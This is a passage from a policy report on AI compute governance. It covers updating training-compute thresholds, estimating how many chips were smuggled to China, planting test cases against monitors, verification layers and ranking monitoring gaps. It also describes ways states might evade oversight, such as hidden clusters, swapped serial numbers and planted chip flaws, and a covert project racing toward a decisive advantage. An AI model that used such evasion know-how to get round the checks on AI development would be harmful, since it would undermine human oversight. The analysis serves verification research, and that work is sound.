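The right threshold varies about 90-fold between the slowest and fastest rates if a revision takes 18 months, but only about twofold if it takes three. Since nobody knows the true rate, a regulator would gain more from speeding up revisions than from estimating the rate better.

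That is an argument for letting a technical body change the threshold without new legislation. Legislators could set the threshold's purpose and limit how far the body may move it, for example to a factor of ten in either direction. The body would review the measurements every three months, publish its reasons and give developers short notice of any change. It could designate individual models in the meantime. In an international agreement, a proposed change could take effect unless a large majority of members objected, so that one state could not preserve a gap by delaying a vote.

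The EU already has some of these powers, as Kumar and Manning note that its AI Office can move the threshold up or down. But Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that the Commission had not committed to an update, although the threshold dated from 2023 and tens of models were likely to pass it within months. He described a conflict between keeping up with the technology and giving companies predictable rules. A published formula and fixed review dates would reduce that conflict, because companies could estimate the next threshold before planning a training run.

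### The cost of a threshold that is too low

The formula could lead a cautious regulator to choose a very low threshold. In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP, about ten times as many as it had identified above 10^25. Most developers covered only because of the lower threshold would be doing nothing dangerous. They would still have to measure their compute, file reports and perhaps wait for approval, which is harder for a university laboratory than for a large company.

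A low threshold would also cause the regulator to miss violations. If its staff can examine 30 models a year thoroughly, 300 reports will leave each with a tenth of the attention. A low threshold for clusters also means more searches of private premises, and Barnett warns that this makes monitoring more difficult and intrusive.

Using two thresholds can reduce these costs. MIRI's proposed agreement would prohibit pre-training above 10^24 FLOP but only monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, according to Rahman. A less restrictive law could use the same structure, requiring a one-page declaration above the lower threshold and audits above the higher one. The regulator could use the declarations to track how capable smaller models were becoming, and lower the audit threshold when the evidence justified it.

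## Estimating how much has been missed

A regulator that keeps its thresholds up to date still needs to know how much activity above them it misses. It can't count that activity, because missed violations don't appear in its records. It also can't calculate its detection rate, which is the number of violations found divided by the number that took place, because the second number includes the ones nobody found.

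Analysts can partly overcome this problem by scaling up from known cases, comparing two incomplete views of the same activity, modelling what a determined violator could hide, or planting test cases to see how many the monitor finds. The most developed estimates are of chips smuggled into China, so they provide most of the actual figures in this section. They help measure hidden hardware but are of little use for measuring hidden training, since the buyer of a smuggled chip may use it for ordinary business.

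### Scaling up from known cases

If a monitor knows what share of violations it catches, it can divide:

total = known cases / detection rate

Suppose a monitor knows of 200,000 smuggled chips (an invented figure). If the monitor detects 10 per cent of smuggled chips, smugglers moved 2 million in total. If it detects 25 per cent, they moved 800,000, and if it detects 80 per cent, they moved 250,000. The evidence is the same in all three cases, but the number missed ranges from 50,000 to 1.8 million.

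An error in the rate changes the total most when the rate is low. If the true rate is 5 per cent instead of 10, the total doubles to 4 million. If it is 75 per cent instead of 80, the total rises by only about 17,000.

The detection rate must also use the same unit as the known cases. If there are ten smuggling schemes, one of 100,000 chips and nine of 1,000 each, a monitor that catches only the largest has found 10 per cent of the schemes but 92 per cent of the chips. Dividing 100,000 chips by 10 per cent would give an estimate of a million smuggled chips, when the true total is 109,000.

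Tax authorities can measure evasion by auditing randomly chosen returns, including those that raise no suspicion. An export-control agency could do the same with chip sales by tracing a random sample of shipments to their final users. Until it does, analysts have to estimate the detection rate in other ways.

### Supermicro and the diversion estimate

Epoch AI applied this method to a database of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025, which it drew from indictments and press investigations. It left out attempts known to have failed. The alleged diversions total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, roughly a quarter of the AI compute that China had bought legally or made itself.

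Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that computing power. The larger, at about 141,000 H100e, involves the American server maker Supermicro. The US Justice Department indicted several of its employees, accusing them of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed them on to China. According to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly states that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025. Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth arrived, because the indictment also states that brokers diverted most of the servers the front company ordered. Counting only the $510 million would reduce the estimate for this case to about 29,000 H100e.

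The other large case is the unexplained difference in Megaspeed's ledger, about 111,000 H100e. According to Epoch AI, anywhere from none to all of those chips could have reached China.

To turn the allegations into an estimate, Epoch AI ran a simulation that repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input. A rough version with single values shows how it works:

1. Taking the middle of each range, Supermicro contributes about 106,000 H100e and Megaspeed about 55,000. The ten other cases add 30,000, for a total of 191,000.
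2. Epoch AI's central assumption is that reporting is 80 per cent accurate, which reduces the total to about 153,000.
3. Its central detection rate is 25 per cent, and 153,000 / 0.25 is about 610,000.

The simulation's median was somewhat lower, at about 530,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The detection rate matters more than any other input, and it doesn't come from evidence about chips. Epoch AI based it partly on the detection rates it cites for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because export violations also involve financial deception. It also expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can uncover earlier shipments.

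That reasoning works for a scheme like the alleged one at Supermicro, which grew over time and left months of orders to examine. It is weaker for a buyer who sets up a company for one purchase and then closes it. Recent cases are also undercounted, because investigations take time to become public. Epoch AI notes a long gap between the Commerce Department's hold on shipments to the front company and the indictment.

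The report gives a 90 per cent interval for the detection rate of 10 to 80 per cent in the main text, but 10 to 60 per cent in a note. In the rough calculation above, a rate of 80 per cent gives 191,000 H100e and a rate of 60 per cent gives 255,000. The discrepancy therefore affects only the low end of the estimate, because the high end depends on the 10 per cent figure in both versions.

### The view from the resale market

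Diverted chips have to reach a user in China, often through a dealer. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise, and reporters can find them. Epoch AI used this market to make a second estimate of the same quantity.

Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal identified more than 70 distributors, and the following month the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. The middle of each range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips, for a total of about 118,000 chips a year.

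Some buyers arrange their own imports without a dealer. Epoch AI assumed that dealers handle 82 per cent of the trade, which raises the rough total to about 144,000 chips. This estimate is very uncertain, because multiplying the two ranges together gives anything from fewer than 8,000 chips to 1.8 million.

The evidence of sales is better for part of 2025. In April the United States began to require a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, and in July it lifted the restriction. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between those months, which Epoch AI converts to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. One dealer, Gate of the Era, reportedly accounted for almost $400 million. Epoch AI raised its upper limit on sales per dealer for those months to allow for dealers that large.

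The resale estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100e and a 90 per cent interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averaged the results of the two simulations, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

That median is closer to the resale figure even though the diversion figure has more weight. Both simulations have a long tail of very high results, so averaging them raises the median. Averaging also narrows the interval, but this is justified only to the extent that the errors in the two estimates are independent. If one misleading news story affects both, the true uncertainty is wider than the published range.

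Smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute at the top of the range, while at the bottom investigators would already have found most of the smuggling. Epoch AI calls it almost certain that the total exceeds 300,000 H100e. That is slightly overconfident, because its own interval leaves about a 5% chance that the total is below 290,000.

### How far the smuggling estimates are independent

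Two earlier estimates are close to Epoch AI's. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, later estimated the number for 2025. The table gives medians, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets, as Epoch AI reports them.

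| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100e, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The figures differ more in H100e than in chips because the analysts assumed different mixes of chip models. Epoch AI thought Blackwells made up a larger share of the 2025 trade than ChinaTalk did, partly because the Financial Times had called Nvidia's B200 the most sought-after and widely available model.

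These estimates share sources, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent estimates would be. Zakaria projected the CNAS figure forward. Epoch AI took its ranges for dealers and their 2024 sales from CNAS, and the two reports use some of the same cases, including a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s that a broker described to The Information, a technology news site. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee also relies on The Information's reporting. Its journalists interviewed people from eight smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. If those brokers exaggerated, all three estimates could be affected.

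Each also has some evidence of its own. For CNAS, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers with export-controlled chips and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. Applying those averages to every listing gives

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips

Grunewald and Fist describe these data as patchy and probably unreliable. Some listings may be fake, and the largest sales probably take place privately. The listings are better evidence that the market exists than of its size.

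Epoch AI's newest evidence concerns diversion and comes from the Supermicro indictment and the customs records for Megaspeed. Neither source depends on what a Chinese dealer told a reporter, so the diversion estimate is a more independent check on the resale figure than CNAS or ChinaTalk.

Building plans are another source of partial evidence. According to The Decoder, Bloomberg found project documents for 39 planned data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai that would use more than 115,000 H100 or H200 chips. The documents contain no explanation of how the owners would get the chips. They show that developers thought they could obtain restricted chips in large numbers, but plans can fail or change, so the 115,000 doesn't belong in a count of chips already in China.

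### Counting what appears on two lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back, then checking how many fish in a second catch have marks. This method, called capture-recapture, would suit compute monitoring well if two channels kept separate lists of what they found.

If the first list has n1 cases, the second has n2, and m cases appear on both, the estimated total is

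N = n1 × n2 / m

If the second list is a fair sample of all cases, the share of its cases that also appear on the first list, m / n2, should be close to the first list's share of all cases, n1 / N. Rearranging gives the formula.

For example, if satellite analysts find 40 undeclared data centres and whistleblowers name 30, with 12 on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. The two lists contain 58 different sites, so about 42 remain undiscovered.

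The obstacle for smuggled chips is that nobody knows m. Epoch AI says it is unclear how many of the chips in the Financial Times report came from the alleged Supermicro scheme. The newspaper mentioned Supermicro servers repeatedly but also named Dell and Asus, and several smugglers could have sold servers from the same maker.

Epoch AI's two lists provide inputs for the formula. The diversion list has about 282,000 H100e. The resale list has about 53,000, of which 9,000 come from cases that appear on both lists.

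| Assumption about the Financial Times chips | On both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| None came from a case on the diversion list | 9,000 H100e | 1.6 million H100e |
| All did | 53,000 H100e | 282,000 H100e |

Neither total is a sound estimate. The second implies that the diversion list missed nothing. The 9,000 H100e known to be on both lists come from five cases in which one source described both the diversion and the sale, so the overlap did not arise by chance.

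The formula also assumes that appearing on one list doesn't change a case's chance of appearing on the other, so the estimate can be wrong even when m is exact. This assumption can fail because journalists read indictments and investigators read newspapers. If whistleblowers in the example above mostly came forward after seeing satellite photographs of their workplaces in the press, the overlap might be 24 sites instead of 12. The estimated total would fall to 50, and the monitor would believe it had missed four data centres when it had missed many more.

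Dependence can also make the formula's total too high. Satellites find large, isolated buildings, while whistleblowers may be more likely to come from city offices with many employees. The two channels would then overlap little even if each found most of what it was suited to find, and a small overlap raises the total.

A monitor can improve future estimates now by having the analysts on each channel record their findings before they see the other channels' findings, with the serial number of every chip or the coordinates of every site. With three or more lists, statisticians can also test for some kinds of dependence between the lists. They still can't estimate activity that no channel can detect, because it has no chance of appearing on any list.

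### Modelling what a violator could hide

Another approach starts with a hypothetical violator. An analyst specifies the violator's budget and preparation time, then estimates how much compute it could obtain through each route on a coverage map before the risk of discovery became too high.

Suppose a state diverts chips in batches of 1,000, each batch has a 2 per cent chance of exposing the operation, and the state will accept a total risk of 20 per cent. It can divert 11 batches, because 1 − 0.98^11 is just under 0.20. A monitor that missed half as many warning signs might raise the chance per batch to 4 per cent, and the state could then divert only five batches. This method needs no known cases, so it can cover a violation that has never happened. But it estimates only how much a state could hide, and its inputs are often guesses.

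*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) includes a model of this kind. Its scenario, called Plan A, is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to move nearly all their AI chips into data centres that each side can audit. The model estimates how many chips a cheating government could keep back.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports an estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide easily, and records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would help trace the rest. The blogger treats the remaining 1.5 per cent as the amount China could have hidden.

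A second estimate covers deliberate cheating. If China ran a competent diversion programme for a year before the agreement, it could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80 per cent interval, which leaves a one-in-five chance that the figure falls outside it. The estimate comes from the scenario's supplement on covert projects, as quoted in a reader's comment below AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a post about further research.

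Under the "unambiguous evidence" standard, a diversion would count as successful even if the United States had strong suspicions or had found a gap in a ledger like Megaspeed's. The estimate also assumes that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently.

A small share can still be a large amount of compute. In the scenario, the world has roughly 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the stock is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. The reader gives a median of 1.5 million H100e, which is before accounting for detection, according to a reply. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1.5 million H100e would perform 10^26 FLOP in about two days, and even 200,000 would take about two weeks.

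The scenario focuses on how far a secret project would fall behind the legal ones. AI Futures Project estimates that with a tenth as much compute, AI systems would take about six times as long (80 per cent interval 3.5 to 8 times) to improve themselves to superhuman levels. Astral Codex Ten reports the scenario's conclusion that a project with 1.5 per cent of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A secret project would need less time if it could copy better algorithms from the legal projects.

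These figures are optimistic compared with recent experience. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e were smuggled, about 3 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025 and more than twice the top of Plan A's range. The two quantities differ because the smuggled chips went to many buyers over two years and left some evidence. Even so, Plan A's range is plausible only if enforcement improves greatly.

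An earlier forecast shows how inaccurate such models can be. In October 2023, before reporters had found much large-scale smuggling, Grunewald and Fist gave a 50 per cent chance that a concerted effort would bring more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024. Using later press reports and market listings, they produced a median estimate for that year of 140,000, about 11 times as high.

The AI Futures Project's post says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain, but expect that further work could improve the analysis considerably. Publishing the chance of discovery assumed for each route would help, because other researchers could then replace those guesses with measurements.

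### Planting test cases

A monitor can measure part of its detection rate by staging violations itself. A small team arranges test cases and keeps a sealed list of them while the analysts carry on with their normal work. The share of test cases the analysts find is an estimate of their chance of finding a similar real violation.

A test should cover the whole process, including whether an analyst acts on the warning. A suitable first set might look like this:

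| Route | Test case | The monitor passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted chips | The export agency sets up a company that tries to buy restricted chips | The seller refuses and reports the attempt |
| Chip ledger | An owner removes ten listed chips before a count | Inspectors identify which ten are missing |
| Rented cloud | A customer splits a known training run between two providers | Analysts connect the parts |
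| Hidden use of a declared site | An operator runs a job that it leaves off its list | Compute accounting or power readings lead to an inspection |
| Undeclared building | A friendly state leaves one data centre off its declaration | Screening leads to a request for a visit |

The tests should include known evasion tricks too. Allen cites a report by The Information that smugglers who had been warned of an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines. The tests should also include some harmless cases, such as a cold-storage warehouse with a large power supply, so that analysts can't score well by flagging everything.

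Kimpson's experiment with current sensors was a small test of this kind, and the software caught all 188 hidden training episodes. The true miss rate for similar episodes could still be as high as about 1.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The experiment doesn't show how often staff at a busy monitoring office would recognise the alarm.

Planted cases are expensive, so a monitor will not have 188 of them for every route. If analysts find 8 out of 10, the 95 per cent interval for the true detection rate runs from about 44 to 97 per cent. If they find 24 out of 30, it runs from about 61 to 92 per cent, which is still wide but narrower than the 10 to 80 per cent that Epoch AI had to assume.

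The result can then replace the borrowed rate in the first method. If analysts find 24 of 30 planted cases, their detection rate is 0.8. If they also find six real cases, they can estimate that there were 6 / 0.8 = 7.5 real cases in total, so they probably missed one or two.

Planted cases give an accurate estimate only if they are as hard to find as real ones, and they are likely to be easier. The test team has a limited budget, obeys the law, and usually won't bribe a customs officer or threaten an employee's family. It also can't use a concealment method that nobody on the team has thought of. The monitor should therefore treat its score on planted cases as an upper estimate of how well it would do against a well-funded state. As with the coverage map, people who didn't design the channels should choose the cases.

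### What silence proves

Monitors will often search and find nothing. How reassuring that is depends on how likely they thought a violation was beforehand and on how good the search was. If p is the earlier probability of a violation and d is the chance that the search would have found one, the probability after an empty search is

p × (1 − d) / (p × (1 − d) + 1 − p)

The numerator is the chance that there was a violation and the search missed it. The denominator adds the chance that there was no violation to find. With p at 20 per cent and d at 80 per cent, the result is 0.04 / 0.84, or about 5 per cent. If the search catches only 30 per cent of violations, the result rises to 0.14 / 0.94, or about 15 per cent.

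| Probability before the search | After an empty search that catches 30 per cent | After an empty search that catches 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 3.6 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 15 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 41 per cent | 17 per cent |

Two governments can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same search when it finds nothing. A government that put the chance of a violation at 50 per cent before a good search would still put it at 17 per cent afterwards, and might want to keep looking. Agreeing on d in advance, and supporting it with planted tests, would at least limit the disagreement to how suspicious each side was at the start.

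A lack of reports about chip smuggling would be weak evidence that little smuggling occurs, because the Bureau of Industry and Security, the main enforcement agency, has had few people looking for it. Grunewald and Fist reported in June 2025 that the bureau had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. As of May 2024, it reportedly had two in-house Mandarin speakers. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and China also limited its investigations inside China. The law encouraged chip companies to do only the checks they needed to avoid liability.

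Grunewald and Fist contrast this with Russia, where outside researchers uncovered large-scale chip smuggling because Ukrainian soldiers collected Russian military equipment and the researchers could examine what was inside. Nobody can examine servers in a Chinese data centre that way, so a lack of similar discoveries there is much weaker evidence that chips aren't being smuggled.

Fewer articles in 2025 gave the number of dealers in China's chip market, so Epoch AI sensibly widened its range from 38–150 dealers to 20–200 rather than concluding that dealers had gone out of business. The market could have grown or shrunk while journalists were covering other subjects.

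Repeating a search helps only if the new search could find what the last one missed. Suppose the estimated chance of a violation is 20 per cent, and each search catches 30 per cent of violations. If two independent searches find nothing, the estimate falls to about 11 per cent. If the second search relies on the same satellite images and assumptions as the first, the estimate may stay close to the 15 per cent reached after the first search.

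A blind spot limits what any number of searches can achieve. Suppose one in ten possible violations would produce no signal in any of the monitor's channels. Even if the monitor catches every other violation, d cannot exceed 90 per cent, and searches that find nothing cannot lower a 20 per cent suspicion below 2.4 per cent. The IAEA's routine visits to Iraq before 1991 had a much lower d, so years of satisfactory inspections should have reduced suspicion very little.

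## Combining channels and choosing which gaps to close first

Adding a second channel with the same blind spot as the first doesn't close the gap, just as repeating the same search doesn't close it. A monitor choosing what to add therefore needs to know which violations all its channels would miss, as well as how good each channel is.

### The six layers

Baker and colleagues group verification methods into six layers, three that rely on hardware and three that rely on people. Each layer is a set of similar methods that, if fully built, could on its own check compliance at declared sites and search for undeclared ones.

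| Layer | What it watches | Undeclared work at known sites | Undeclared sites | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code and data on each chip | Chips sign a record of every job | Chips refuse to run forbidden jobs | Existing chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Traffic does not fit the declared jobs | Inspectors track chips from factory to disposal | Suits existing chips, but the strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
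| Sensors outside the chips | Power use, heat and similar readings | Chips do more work than the operator declared | Sealed servers refuse to run forbidden jobs | Suits existing chips, but the analysis is unfinished |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to disclose | Yes | Yes | Could start soon |
| Staff interviews | What staff reveal by mistake | Yes | Yes | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Informants, communications and computer networks | Yes | Yes | Already in use, but hard for other states to check |

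Chip tracking and sealed servers could swap places in the table, because both work with either type of device.

Security features inside the chips could give the clearest view of a job, but they are the hardest to trust. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such features. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

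Taps and sensors avoid that expense, though a precise system might need one device per chip. The layers that rely on people have many potential witnesses in a large project. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models, though a secret project would presumably use fewer.

### How independent the layers are

Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as largely independent, which is fair for undeclared work at a known site. A chip's records, its network traffic and its power use are different kinds of physical evidence, so a trick that falsifies one may leave the others intact.

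The most serious exception is a flaw planted during design or manufacture. Ansari notes that even a state with a specialised laboratory could not realistically alter thousands of chips one at a time, whereas a planted flaw would affect a whole production run. Such a flaw could defeat the on-chip layer at every site at once. If the auditor used the same type of chip, it could also corrupt the re-run jobs that complement the external sensors. Baker and colleagues suggest having the operator convert its code to run on hardware the auditor trusts.

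The claim is weaker for undeclared sites, because nobody can attach a tap or a sensor to a chip they don't know exists. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that chips that refuse forbidden jobs give assurance only after someone finds the chip factories and perhaps the older clusters, probably with help from people and satellite images. Tracking chips from the factory has a similar problem with chips already sold. If the first inventory omits a batch of chips, all three hardware layers may miss it. They would also miss training on thousands of consumer devices, because they cover only AI chips.

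A small, loyal team can defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews, and the team could be even smaller if AI systems take over more of the engineering. Intelligence agencies depend less on staff being willing to talk because they can also intercept messages and break into computer networks.

The layers can also strengthen one another. A state that wanted to sabotage the chips would need people to find or plant a weakness, and a hardware manufacturing specialist told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design. Even so, a monitor looking for hidden sites would be safer counting the six layers as about three: hardware, staff and intelligence.

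### What a shared weakness costs

Suppose a monitor has three channels, each of which misses half of all violations. If they fail independently, all three will miss

0.5^3 = 12.5 per cent

Now suppose that all three rely on the same sales records, and that in 30 per cent of cases those records are false. Each channel still misses half of violations overall, so it must miss 2/7 of the remaining cases, because 0.3 + 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.5. Together, the three channels miss

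0.3 + 0.7 × (2/7)^3 ≈ 32 per cent

Violations would escape about two and a half times as often in the second situation, even though the monitor would have the same evidence about each channel in both. The table shows what happens if the monitor adds a fourth channel.

| Fourth channel | Misses on its own | All four miss |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on the same sales records | 50 per cent | 30 per cent |
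| Independent of the others | 50 per cent | 16 per cent |
| Independent of the others, but weak | 80 per cent | 25 per cent |

An independent channel that caught only 4 per cent of violations would help as much as one that caught half but relied on the same records as existing channels. A monitor that already has a chip ledger, customs data and bank records might therefore gain more by interviewing the electricians who connect large buildings to the grid than by buying another database of invoices.

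A monitor can look for shared weaknesses by planting test cases and recording which channels find each one. If three channels each miss 15 of 30 cases and their misses are independent, about four cases should escape all three. The shared weakness described above would raise that to nine or ten. The analysts should then find out what the missed cases have in common before spending money on another channel.

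### What can be deployed, and when

Some of the best remedies for a shared weakness don't exist yet. Ansari rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware. Seven monitor what chips are doing, six verify claims about them, and seven enforce rules. Several appear at more than one readiness level because a simple version is available before a secure one.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
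| Usable now | Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring, analysis of trade data, site inspections |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Customer identity checks, chip registries, location checks by software |
| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant counters of a chip's operations, proofs of how a developer trained a model, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that cannot start without cryptographic approval from several governments |

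Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are also the least mature. That is true of counters and training proofs, but Ansari also rates site inspections, power monitoring and chip registries as well suited to a treaty. Site inspections and power monitoring could be used today if governments agreed. A treaty could therefore begin with less conclusive methods and add better ones later.

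Ansari cites an estimate that counters on chips would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread widely. If work began in January 2027, the counters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari expects chip manufacturing to remain concentrated enough for governments to impose such features until about 2032 in a pessimistic case, or 2036 in an optimistic one. In the pessimistic case, the counters may arrive too late even on the fastest schedule.

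These ratings are based on one author's reading of published work rather than a survey of engineers. Companies may also have made more progress than they have published. Location checks have already moved faster than the April 2026 rating implied. In November, Nvidia announced that it would require its location software at some foreign cloud providers.

The security a mechanism needs depends on who might attack it. Ansari expects most companies to look for weaknesses in software, which existing protections can largely address. Well-funded criminal or other non-state groups might also tamper with some chips physically. Against a state, the realistic aim is for tampering to leave evidence that an inspector can find. A domestic regulator can therefore use mechanisms that would be too weak for a treaty between rivals.

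### Ranking the gaps

Once a coverage map has shown where the gaps are, the monitor can ask the same questions about each one:

1. How much compute could a violator use through this gap?
2. How long would it need to prepare?
3. What is the current chance of detecting it?
4. What would it cost to improve that chance, and what would people have to reveal?

The first two answers give the number of operations, F, that a violator could perform within a planning period. If a new measure would raise the chance of detection from d0 to d1, its value for money is

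F × (d1 − d0) / cost

Measures for closing gaps can be compared by the expected reduction in undetected operations per dollar. A measure that won't be ready within the period scores zero, and estimates such as Ansari's help identify these measures.

The table applies the formula to three gaps in an imaginary country over two years. The chip counts, preparation times, chances and costs are all invented. The calculation assumes that chips run at 40 per cent utilisation and that each measure works from the first day.

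| | Cloud capacity rented under several names | Undeclared job in a declared data centre | Diverted chips in an undeclared building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips available | 20,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 15,000 H100e |
| Preparation | 1 month | 1 month | 18 months |
| Operations possible in two years | 4.8 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 9.5 × 10^25 |
| Chance of detection now | 10 per cent | 20 per cent | 40 per cent |
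| Proposed measure | Providers pool rental records | Power sensors and re-run jobs | Chip registry with location checks |
| Chance afterwards | 60 per cent | 70 per cent | 65 per cent |
| Cost | $20 million | $100 million | $30 million |
| What people must reveal | Customers' identities and the size of their jobs | Details of models and workloads | Where chips are and who owns them |
| Fewer undetected operations per $10 million | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 7.9 × 10^24 |

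Pooling rental records is clearly the best value. It needs no new hardware, and it addresses a gap that anyone with enough money and a few company names can exploit. The ranking of the other two options depends on the planning period. Over three years, the undeclared building could operate for 18 months instead of six, and the chip registry would become better value than the sensors.

The score leaves out intrusiveness because nobody can sensibly assign a number to the harm from a leaked military secret. It is better to rule out measures that the parties won't accept and then rank the rest. If the operators in this example refused to let anyone re-run their jobs, the monitor would need a different measure for the declared data centres, perhaps with a lower chance of detection.

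The formula also assumes that violators don't react to the new measure. This is reasonable for a company that uses whichever route is most convenient, but a state may compare all three and choose the safest. Its chance of being caught is 10 per cent at first. After the providers pool their records, it can switch to a declared data centre, where the chance is 20 per cent. Adding the chip registry next would leave that figure unchanged, but adding the sensors would raise it to 40 per cent.

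A monitor concerned mainly about states should first improve detection on the route where it is weakest, even when another measure offers better value by the formula. It should repeat the ranking after each improvement.

### Whether monitoring AI means monitoring all computing

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, doubts that anyone can confine monitoring to a few dangerous activities. His *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024) argues that "AI" is a loose name for many uses of ordinary computing, and that no clear line separates its governance from the governance of computing in general. In the abstract of *It's Just Distributed Computing*, he adds that controlling AI capabilities would mean controlling data, computing power, networks and software, or "total control of distributed computing". He prefers rules for specific applications.

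Mueller's colleagues at the Internet Governance Project draw a similar conclusion about a pause in AI development. Their *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) argues that an effective pause would involve surveillance and control of computing worldwide, and that governments would be reluctant to let rivals inspect their most advanced systems. The group had earlier promoted an international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and found it easier to work out what the body should do than to get rival states to commit to it.

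Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A, the proposed US–Chinese agreement, against the surveillance objection. The plan's chip rules apply mainly to factories that make specialised AI chips, companies that buy them and data centres that house them. The blogger compares these rules to American rules on addictive medicines, which require manufacturers and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. The medicine rules create a lot of paperwork, but most people have little to do with them.

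Consumer devices are poor substitutes for AI chips. Plan A estimates that a developer would need 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model, and no government could assemble that many in secret. Astral Codex Ten points out that the Trump administration imposed identity checks on chipmakers' customers and those customers' own customers in January 2026, with little public protest.

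The blogger concedes that Plan A has drawbacks. It would ban the training of new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If production of consumer hardware approached twice its current level, governments might have to tax it or require chips that can't train AI. The blogger guesses that chipmaking would become one of the most tightly regulated industries. Plan A would also eventually let either the United States or China halt the chips in data centres, which goes well beyond monitoring and raises the objection to kill switches again.

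The reply is the stronger argument on scope for now. A $40,000 chip is easy to tell apart from a laptop, though Mueller may be right that AI software has no clear boundary. This hardware distinction becomes less useful as thresholds fall. A rule for clusters of 10,000 H100s affects a few large companies, while MIRI's limit of 16 would affect many universities and small businesses. Ansari calls Mueller's view the strongest sceptical position and accepts that frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

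Mueller's alternative would then look better, because rules for AI in hospitals or weapons apply regardless of where the model was trained. But a government could not use those rules to detect that another was secretly training a model.

The Internet Governance Project argues that other states could not force a powerful government to obey a pause, even if they reliably caught it cheating. Narrower rules have the same problem. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls and suspending one's own compliance as possible responses. These would all hurt the cheating government, but it might accept the harm if it thought it was about to gain a decisive lead.

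### Protecting the secrets of the people being checked

Routine checks can expose secrets, just as challenge inspections can. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. To check a declaration, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also show which sites do military work and how quickly the country could gather computing power in a crisis.

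Better analysis can increase the fear of spying. A series of harmless-looking reports might reveal how often a company runs experiments, especially if an analyst combines them with satellite images and job advertisements. The state supplying the data must also consider what future AI systems could infer from it. If it supplies less data in response, the other side becomes less certain and asks for more access, which increases the fear further. Daley warns that a technically stronger monitor can therefore make agreement harder.

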